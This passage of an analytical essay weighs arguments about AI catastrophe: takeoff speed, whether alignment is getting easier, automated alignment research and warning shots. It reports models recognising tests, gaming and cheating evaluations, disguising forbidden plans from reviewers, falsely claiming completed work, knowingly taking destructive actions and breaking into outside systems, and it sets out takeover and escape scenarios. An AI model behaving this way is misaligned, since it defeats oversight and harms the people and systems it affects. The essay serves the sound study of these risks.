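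Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports figures OpenAI published on how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. The agents completed 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of assignments to write code for running trained models. Researchers who worked on the main training phase of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

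Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that the April 2026 version did better than the humans 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the 2025 models. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI is already speeding up its own development, but that an AI able to design and build its successor entirely by itself does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

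These figures support one part of Alexander's argument, since AIs that do useful research have arrived well before any AI that can defeat humanity. But these AIs mostly speed up research into making AI more capable, which leaves less time to use them for safety. The figures also don't measure progress on alignment, and most come from companies with an interest in looking advanced.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

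More capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. Somewhat simplified, their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1.

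The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at about 1, because efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. A unit of algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by about 2.7, which they estimate is worth 6.5 points on the Epoch index. The gain per point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive.

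To estimate the actual gain, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. They assumed that AI had given no clear benefit in early 2025, when the index was 16 points lower. The average gain per point is then 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent, which is below the threshold. They think the engineers very likely exaggerated, so the true average may be even lower.

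This is some evidence against an explosion already under way, but weak evidence about the next few years. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which the gain was probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold. The result is also sensitive to the other numbers. If the return to research were 1.7 instead of 1, a gain of 9 percent would roughly meet the threshold (1.7 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 1). In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

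Progress that falls short of the threshold could still be fast, because the threshold is defined for constant computing power, and the computing power used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. But an acceleration that passes the threshold may soon run out. Experiments need chips, training needs data, and some research needs human judgement, so AI might greatly improve one part of the process and then be held back by the others. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double in speed. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that adding more agents and computing power brings more waste and repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of existing methods, concludes that studies do not yet establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

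Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. In the narrow case, AI could improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as coding, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient, while its other abilities improved slowly. This could be a problem for the gradual-takeoff model, because if alignment research depends on judgements that are hard to verify, AI might speed up the work that creates the danger long before it speeds up the work that reduces it.

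Continuous progress can also leave little time. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations of AI away, and each generation improves on the last by the same amount. At six months per generation, that takes five years. If the first generation takes six months but each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, all ten take about 27 months, and the last three together take about three months. This would still be a gradual takeoff, with many intermediate systems over more than two years, but people would have only weeks to study each of the systems that most resembled a superintelligence.

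### Why pessimists expect gradual progress to fail

In 2022 Soares described a "sharp left turn", a point at which he expects an AI's abilities to start carrying over to many kinds of problem it never met in training, but its good behaviour not to. He argues that failed plans correct an AI's false beliefs, but that nothing similar corrects its values, because an AI with the wrong values can still make excellent plans. He relies on a comparison with evolution, in which people's intelligence carried over from life on the savannah to building rockets, but the pursuit of reproductive success, which evolution selected for, did not.

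If Soares is right, alignment methods that work on every intermediate system could fail on the one that matters. He also thinks the change in ability could be abrupt. In one version of this worry, Alexander imagines that 999 out of 1,000 training runs produce a bundle of simple habits and one produces an AI that plans toward a goal. Alexander thought steady progress up to 2023 was some evidence against such a jump, and the small steps since then are further evidence. But if the turn comes at a level of ability that no AI has reached, good behaviour so far cannot rule it out, and nobody has been able to observe it. Confidence that it will happen therefore has to come from theory and from the comparison with evolution.

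An AI's behaviour can change abruptly even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that has no chance of taking over gains nothing by trying, so it may behave well whatever its goals are. As its abilities grow, an attempt could become worthwhile, and the first AI to reach that point might be the first to plan one seriously. All the experience people had gained by then would come from AIs for which an attempt was not worthwhile. Alexander's sleeper agents pose the same problem, and they also deceive people on purpose.

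Humanity could also lose control without any sudden event. In one scenario Alexander considered, superweapons turn out to be impossible, so hostile AIs have no reason to wait for one. They can help build more capable AIs while people hand over more and more of industry, government and the military, until humans stop mattering. As in Barnett's stories, this could happen even if the AIs were only slightly misaligned. Extra years would not obviously help, because each step may look sensible to the people who take it.

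### Does the case for doom need a sudden jump?

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story in which a company builds an AI called Sable. A new technique lets Sable become more intelligent by running on more chips, and the company leaves it working on mathematics problems overnight. Sable starts thinking in a way that its monitors cannot follow, escapes, and eventually takes over the world.

When Alexander reviewed the book in 2025, he objected that the new technique seemed to have been invented to make the story work. It replaced many competing AIs that improve over years with a single AI that suddenly goes from safe to dangerous, which is where MIRI and the moderates disagree. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should have spent more time defending it, and if they don't, it is hard to see why they included it. He preferred the story in *AI 2027*,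 a scenario he had helped write, in which companies gradually hand the economy to a misaligned AI because doing so makes money. That story can also end in extinction, so he objects to the suddenness, not to the idea that gradual progress can be fatal.

In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that near-certain doom depends on a fast takeoff, which the two barely mention, let alone defend. They write that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this is a reason to expect failure only if present systems are so different from a superintelligence that people can learn nothing from studying them. If AI improves continuously, she argued, people get more than one try. She added that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein,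 but that it has spent plenty of time there.

Harms answered her in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED stands for the book's title). He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly likely, but he doesn't think the core argument depends on one. In his view, even if progress were slow, AIs would still have alien goals that nobody knows how to choose, and would still gain by taking power. He pointed out that Sable doesn't become vastly superintelligent until after it has defeated humanity, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that they didn't need to assume a fast takeoff.

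Harms agrees that a slow takeoff would help and that work on today's systems is relevant, but he thinks it will not be enough. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but if they had only one chance, a mistake would kill everyone, however much they had learned beforehand. He likewise sees failures with weaker AIs as practice on an easier problem rather than extra tries at the real one.

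Harms is right that continuous progress does not by itself give people a second chance after a superintelligence has taken over. But the asteroid comparison shows only that failure would be final. The likelihood of failure depends on how good the practice on intermediate AIs was, and engineers do sometimes succeed at the first real attempt after years of tests on something similar. A pessimist who infers near-certain failure from having a single try must also claim that this practice will leave people far from ready. The sharp left turn or widespread sleeper agents would support that claim. Gradual progress makes both less certain, without ruling out either.

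In a comment on Harms's post, Collier also questioned the supposed single try, doubting that any misaligned superintelligence would automatically be able to take over the world. Designing biological weapons, for example, might require many slow experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace. A takeover's success also depends on what the defenders can do, and by then they would have powerful AIs of their own. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs surpass human experts but cannot defeat humanity alone. This range extends Alexander's interval between useful and lethal AI into the early stages of superintelligence.

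She thought people might be fine because progress will be gradual, but she clarified that she was not predicting safety and would have accepted a book arguing that the chance of death is unacceptably high. She objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that every current plan must fail. Another commenter defended them, arguing that each generation of AI already combines several big advances, much as Sable does, and that researchers have repeatedly failed to predict how AIs would get around safeguards. Even this commenter expected reality to be somewhat more continuous than the story.

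In a reply to Collier in the same discussion, the writer, apparently Harms, concedes that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and adds that nobody can know exactly what state alignment research will be in when the first superintelligence arrives. These points don't undermine the case for serious danger, but the book alone doesn't justify being 95 percent sure of catastrophe.

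### How likely it is, and how much hope it gives

The evidence on pace is mostly about how likely a gradual takeoff is. AI has improved through many intermediate systems so far, and the feedback loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. A probability of only a few percent for gradual takeoff would be hard to defend, and Harms's argument doesn't require one that low. Most of the disagreement is about the chance of survival if takeoff is gradual.

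Suppose a pessimist thinks a gradual takeoff is 70 percent likely and that humanity has no chance of surviving a sudden one. To remain 95 percent certain of catastrophe, she can give humanity at most about a 7 percent chance of surviving a gradual takeoff (0.05/0.70). If she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a gradual takeoff would leave people enough time, she can give them at most about a 14 percent chance of then getting working solutions from their AIs and keeping control afterwards.

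She could defend a figure that low if she had strong reasons to expect a sharp left turn, or to think that most intermediate AIs will be hostile and their work impossible to check. Showing that these things could happen is not enough, because a moderate who gives them even odds already accepts that. The moderate also can't justify a high chance of survival just by showing that progress is smooth. A takeoff in which AIs are trustworthy and the last stages take years offers much more hope than one in which the last three generations arrive in three months, and the faster version looks more likely now than it did in 2023, given recent figures on AI-assisted research.

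## Is alignment turning out easier than feared?

A gradual takeoff gives people time, but they can use it well only if the AIs that arrive along the way are reasonably trustworthy, which depends on how hard alignment is. People who think alignment is turning out easier than the pessimists feared have at least three hopes. The most optimistic is alignment by default, in which the ordinary training that turns a language model into a useful product also gives it good enough values. Others expect alignment to take more work but no new ideas, because developers can keep finding faults and correcting them with better versions of existing methods. Some doubt that humans will solve the problem themselves, but expect AI systems to do the research for them.

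Evidence for one of these hopes is often not evidence for another. For example, a chatbot's politeness is weak evidence for alignment by default, but it doesn't show that an AI could do useful research on alignment.

### Good values by default

Alignment by default requires ordinary training to shape what an AI wants, not just how it behaves while people are watching. Good values also have to survive the further training that makes the AI a capable agent, and they have to include leaving people in charge, because keeping people alive but powerless would still be a catastrophe. An AI that behaved well throughout training and turned on people once it had the power would refute alignment by default, but too late to help. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being observed would be earlier evidence against it.

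Scott Alexander's optimism starts from how much language models already know about human values, which they seem to have picked up from text. People once worried that nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of those values. The remaining task is to make models act on that knowledge. One method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI scores a model's answers against written principles and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pessimists reply that the scoring affects only a few aspects of behaviour and leaves the rest to chance. In his 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander answers that research on "emergent misalignment" suggests otherwise.

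Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described the original experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without disclosing the flaws. When the researchers then asked the model about subjects other than programming, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave people dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. The effect disappeared in a comparison run where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same kind of code in both cases, so the misalignment apparently came from what the behaviour implied about the assistant's character.

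Alexander takes this to mean that "good" and "evil", as humans understand them, are broad directions inside a language model. Pushing the model toward one in a few respects also moves much of the rest of its character in that direction, so training would not have to cover every situation an AI might meet.

The experiment only partly supports this. Bad behaviour spread from a narrow lapse in a model that was already well behaved, but most of its answers stayed normal, and the experiment did not test how far training can push a model towards good behaviour. The result is also alarming, because a small and apparently technical set of examples changed the model's character in a way few people reading them would have predicted.

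Alexander does not expect good character to prevail easily, because the first AIs able to eliminate humanity will also have been trained to get things done, which rewards drive and gathering resources. He hopes they will turn out like a workaholic who would still never kill for money. He therefore gives even odds that those AIs would want humanity gone if companies make only the usual commercial effort at safety. Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and his five-step estimate includes a 70 percent chance of no catastrophic misalignment by default. Either figure is incompatible with near-certain doom unless humanity is very likely to lose control in some other way.

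### Are present systems friendly, or only weak?

Bentham's Bulldog bases his 70 percent estimate partly on observation. He argues that training nudges models toward answers people like, and that the resulting models have so far been nice and friendly. Harms disputes this in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, pointing to Microsoft's Sydney, xAI's Grok and a flattering version of GPT-4o, which all behaved antisocially more than once. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, including Claude, and that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. When the two talked, Bentham's Bulldog conceded part of the point, saying the models hadn't been so much nice as not "agentic", meaning they did little on their own initiative.

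Harms also thinks that training on human approval teaches the wrong thing, because it rewards a model for saying what people want to hear when it can tell that the truth is unwelcome. If slaveholders had trained an AI this way, he says, it would have learned to argue for slavery. Harms calls this overfitting, meaning that the model learns accidental features of the training data along with the intended pattern. He quotes an example from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI is trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these would get the barn painted, so nobody could tell from the barn which one the AI had acquired.

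GPT-4o's flattery is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but weaker evidence about current methods, because developers no longer rely on human approval alone. Harms notes that Claude, probably the best-behaved model, gets less of its alignment training from human ratings than many earlier models, and learns from AI feedback based on a written constitution. He replies that this moves the difficulty into the constitution, and asks whether Claude has the correct position on population ethics and how anyone would know. But avoiding a catastrophe requires an AI to let people go on deciding such questions, not to answer them correctly itself. That is a smaller demand, though nobody has shown how to guarantee it either.

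Harms adds that even if tests found no misbehaviour, he would not believe that language models are aligned. This is coherent only if passing the tests is weak evidence, because anyone who treats misbehaviour as evidence against alignment must treat its absence as some evidence for alignment. How strong that evidence is depends on how often a misaligned AI would pass. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of having good values, and that a model with good values passes a certain audit 95 percent of the time. A pass raises the 10 percent to about 12 percent if a misaligned model would pass 80 percent of the time, and to about 35 percent if it would pass 20 percent of the time.

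### What developers find when they test

People who hope to improve known methods step by step rely on such tests even more. For their approach to work, serious faults have to show up while they are still harmless, and repairs made to one generation of models have to last into the next or be easy to redo. A serious fault that survived several rounds of repair while the models kept passing their tests would prove this hope wrong, as would evidence that the repairs mostly teach models to hide their faults.

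Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence about the alignment of its own models. Its most comprehensive alignment test is an automated audit that looks for bad behaviour in simulated situations. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model got the best scores of any so far, and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep the limits people had set. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit used roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model beat recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

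The safety results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 are more mixed. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, as "very low". The two ratings may not cover exactly the same models, but Anthropic's estimate of the risk seems to have risen while the audit scores improved.

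Alignment can improve while risk rises, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling that model its best-aligned release by a significant margin and also, probably, the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. If bad actions become half as frequent but each does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by half. The hope of making AI safe step by step therefore depends on behaviour improving faster than the possible damage grows.

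Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so at significant rates and did not always mention it in its written reasoning, where researchers would look first. Mythos 5 also sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that it was transgressing. This failing is different from confusion about what people want, so more knowledge of human values would not fix it.

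*Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that certain kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common when researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test. The commentator agrees with Anthropic that awareness of being tested has distorted the results only slightly so far, but predicts that later models will get better at spotting tests and mention it less often. The modest effect suggests that passing a test is still some evidence of good behaviour, but a model could pass and still behave much worse when it gets an opportunity that no test has offered. Real opportunities have occasionally arisen by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during what their instructions described as a simulation.

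Outsiders have checked little of this. Anthropic names METR among the organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but METR (2026) looked at how far the model might speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's August argument that misalignment risk is low, but they describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. The company has published enough unflattering results to make wholesale fabrication unlikely, but its choice of tests and its interpretation of the results still warrant some skepticism.

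### AI systems as alignment researchers

Leaving the research to AIs works only if useful AIs arrive before lethal ones, as in Alexander's 2023 argument, and people can check their results. Misaligned AIs might deliberately do poor work (sandbagging), but Alexander argues in his 2026 post that this would be difficult. To make its successor share its goals, a misaligned AI would need to do good alignment research for its own use while showing people a faked version. That is harder than just doing badly, and people might catch it by reading its internal signals or playing several AIs off against one another. He also sees a reason for pessimism even if the AIs are willing, because alignment is partly philosophical and far from the tasks with clear answers on which companies mostly train them.

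The most direct evidence comes from an August 2026 study at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave AI agents ten familiar faults to correct: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, power seeking, social bias, inventing facts, hiding uncertainty, leaking private information, gaming a stated goal, obeying instructions hidden in documents, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

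For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent read the literature and earlier results, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The rules forbade using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. On each test the score was

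share of gap closed = (result after training − result before) / (perfect result − result before).

A model that goes from 60 percent honest answers to 80 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the test scores, which falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. The agents therefore couldn't succeed with a trick that worked on only one test.

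For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. But the gains were partial, and in two comparisons on sycophancy the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. But giving the agents a human idea to start from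 did not help them, which suggests that they did not need human guidance on problems of this kind.

A smaller trial came closer to the hoped-for case, in which one AI aligns a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it produced a set of only 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, which had the full training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the 65 percent probably overstates how well the method would do on other tests.

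The researchers confirmed that agents in the main study cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most cases the agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a method that the study reports. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an AI more intent on high scores might manipulate the evaluation itself.

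### Research that nobody can check

Chen and colleagues conclude that automated work on well-understood faults may be practical in the near term. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, are much more pessimistic about automating alignment as a whole. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that AIs doing alignment research could lead people to release a dangerously misaligned system even if none of those AIs attempted sabotage.

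Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. At every step, researchers have to estimate how likely it is that the new AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. They can't measure this directly, because giving a dangerous AI real power to see what it does would risk the harm they are trying to prevent. They rely instead on honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. If so, training AIs to produce research that humans approve of will leave in the mistakes that humans tend to miss. AIs also make mistakes that people don't expect. One might save a test for hidden plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model taking it would know it was being tested.

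Other sciences correct errors by trying things out. Physicists believed that a substance called the aether carried light, but experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, people might discover an error only by releasing a misaligned AI. Current models also give reason to doubt the quality of unsupervised work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of cases.

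Combining many results is also difficult. In its *Risk Report* (2026), for example, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does, and unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support the claim: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the details of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment tests. Each alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that hidden misalignment starts at even odds and that each line of evidence alone would divide the odds by four. If the four are independent, together they lower the probability to about 0.4 percent. If all four depend on one mistaken assumption, such as that models rarely recognise a test, they may be worth little more than one of them, and the probability stays near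 20 percent. Anthropic may have allowed for the overlap, but Bowkis and colleagues think nobody knows how to check the kind of judgement needed to decide how much to allow.

Researchers could partly test whether alignment research can be left to AIs by planting faults in models and asking automated teams whether the models are safe. Confident wrong answers would be strong evidence against leaving it to them. Right answers would be weaker evidence in favor, because human researchers can only plant faults they have already thought of.

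The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument to explain why they chose faults that existing tests can measure, and they thank Bowkis for his comments. They accept that their agents can't work on faults that are too new or too rare to have a test. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because some serious faults may appear only during days of work, which makes every experiment longer. They are optimistic about faults that people can already measure, but the pessimists' case for doom is mainly about the rest.

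### From present systems to much stronger ones

In the scenario that Alexander, a moderate, considers most likely, AIs that do research about as well as the best humans arrive in the early 2030s and work mainly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They build probes that detect deception. Developers then train models against the probes, which sometimes makes the models honest and sometimes teaches them to hide their deception better. The probes work well enough, partly by luck, that when superintelligence arrives, people can trust it to finish the work of alignment. Alexander admits that small changes to the story would make the probes fail. He also suspects that he is optimistic because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws, and he notes that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic.

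The 2026 results give his scenario some support, but only over small increases in model size and capability. The agents' methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on, but even the larger models had only a few billion parameters, far fewer than a leading system. Sonnet 5 was only two points below Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive long further training on other tasks, which any more capable successor would go through. In its Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges as one limitation of its argument that a model's abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

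Harms would say that the distance hardly matters, because a weak AI behaves acceptably whatever it wants. If he is right, people would learn little about the first AI that can win from a hundred more generations of good audits. But if good behaviour by weak systems is almost no evidence of good values, it isn't evidence of bad values either. A pessimist then has to base confidence in failure on something else, such as the comparison with evolution, the argument about overfitting, or cases where models knowingly overstep. Suppose humanity has a 70 percent chance of surviving if success with present systems carries over, and none if it doesn't. Someone who is 95 percent sure of catastrophe must then be about 93 percent sure that it won't carry over. Models that cheat on impossible tasks and knowingly transgress make failure a serious possibility, but they don't justify that much confidence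 by themselves, especially while developers can still find and reduce such faults.

Chen and colleagues suggest a project that could narrow the disagreement: training a model to predict which new faults the next generation of AI will show, using only what researchers knew about the generation before. Past generations could supply the training data. If the forecasts kept succeeding as AIs became more capable, it would be harder to argue that experience with one generation teaches people little about the next. Repeated failures would give pessimists much better grounds to expect an unpleasant surprise. Even a long run of successes would involve only AIs that could not yet defeat humanity, so Harms could still reasonably ask whether the forecasts would hold for the first one that could.

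## Would warning shots be noticed and used?

Audits and forecasts may persuade researchers, but some moderates expect everyone else to learn about the danger from an accident. In their model, an AI does something frightening while people can still switch it off, and people then become careful enough to survive the more powerful systems that follow. Lawfare's article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the two do not settle, including what happens before the first superhuman AI.

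In the model, four things have to go right. A serious failure has to happen before any AI can defeat humanity. People have to recognise it as a sign of what stronger AIs might do, rather than as an ordinary accident. They have to act on it, and their response has to be enough.

Pessimists who call doom nearly certain mean that it is nearly certain if somebody builds superintelligence. A warning shot that led to a lasting ban would save humanity, but it wouldn't lower that probability. A warning shot would lower it only if it made people build superintelligence later or more carefully than they otherwise would.

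### A frightening failure while people can still react

In a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines a warning shot as a specific AI-related disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid about AI safety as they were about terrorism after 9/11 or COVID in March 2020. He gives a 50 percent chance that one happens before the point of no return. Because his definition includes the fear, that estimate covers both the event and widespread alarm about it, but not what people then do.

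He expects a warning shot mainly because AIs are gaining intelligence faster than they are losing their capacity for stupid mistakes. Their current failures are bizarre and uncoordinated. But an AI might become clever enough to run an important system and do something horrible with it in an organised way before it is clever enough to wait until nobody could catch it.

A major warning shot requires people to put AIs in charge of dangerous systems while the AIs still make mistakes such as acting too early. Alexander thinks people will probably move more slowly, starting with small subsystems and fixing the errors before they hand over more. Superintelligence might therefore appear in a laboratory before AIs control many dangerous systems, and it would know to wait. Smaller failures may not frighten anyone. If an AI crashes a self-driving car, companies and journalists can call it a normal bug,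 whatever the AI's motives were.

A capable hostile AI has good reasons to wait. If it tried to take over and failed, people would shut it down and watch its successors more closely, and its chances improve as people hand over more of the economy to AI. But waiting helps only if the AI is still around when the opportunity comes, and Alexander points out that most AIs should expect to be replaced before then. Suppose an AI has a 2 percent chance of succeeding today, and a 1 percent chance of still being in use when an attempt would be sure to work. It does better to try today, even though it has a 98 percent chance of failing, quite possibly where people can see it.

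Waiting becomes the better choice again if the AI expects its successors to share its goals and there is a 10 percent chance that one of them eventually wins. Early attempts are therefore more likely if each generation's goals differ from the last's. Pessimists have some reason to expect this, since they think developers cannot choose an AI's goals. Alexander adds that many people commit terrorist attacks that have no chance of achieving anything, and that AIs may also make hopeless attempts.

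### Why pessimists expect people to waste a warning

In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" and give several reasons not to rely on warning shots. They recall that some people argued around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if anyone saw an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. By August 2025 researchers had seen both, though only some of the time and in contrived tests, and hardly anybody reacted. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the signs will get much clearer, because they don't expect the damage an AI does to grow in proportion to its progress toward superintelligence.

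They also think early alarms make later ones less effective. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same online material, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early, and everyone else correctly dismisses it. By the time the technology justifies the concern, people are used to dismissing it.

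People could draw the wrong lesson even from an unmistakable disaster, since it would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then argue that they need to move faster to build defences against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a smarter one.

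Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID as their historical example. Some biologists do gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on whether a laboratory leak started the pandemic, but they think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban the riskiest experiments. As of August 2025, such research continued largely without restriction.

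The COVID example suggests that governments will respond to a disaster, but not necessarily by addressing what might cause the next one. They did a great deal in 2020, but directed most of it at the virus and not at research that might produce another pandemic. After 9/11 the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in this second case, because some American officials already wanted to remove that government and used the attacks as their excuse. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government had prepared for it.

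In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms is just as doubtful about the blogger's estimate of 60 percent that, if AIs turned out to be misaligned, people would catch one misbehaving and shut it down. He writes that the AI would have to be scary, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of those five steps had an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about one in three. Bentham's Bulldog had cited Chernobyl as a precedent for shutting down a technology, but Harms points out sarcastically that countries are still building nuclear power stations. He thinks that after something like an AI-made biological weapon, governments would more likely close civilian projects and fund their own heavily, racing one another for military advantage.

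Harms uses one in three as an illustration, not an estimate. The steps are probably not independent, because a failure that terrifies everyone also makes it easier to cooperate. His list ends with a near-permanent ban, though a delay of several years might be enough. But a race between governments is a serious possibility, and could leave humanity worse off than if there had been no warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if people respond sensibly to a warning shot, developers may not understand AI well enough to learn from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They could learn from the disaster because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong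 inside it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure how well they could hack, and had assigned them to get the best possible score. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and OpenAI later established that its own models were responsible.

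Other cases became public around the same time, including the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic has described. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say the trouble began in May, when agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet. They complain that the company was not open about it until the end of July, and that the public did not learn until August how much worse things were than the first announcements had implied.

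These incidents are good evidence for the first part of the warning-shot model. AIs far too weak to defeat humanity exceeded the limits set for them in the real world, without waiting until they were stronger. But they were trying to get a high score on a test, so they had no reason to wait. Their behaviour is weak evidence about how an AI that wants power and understands its situation would act.

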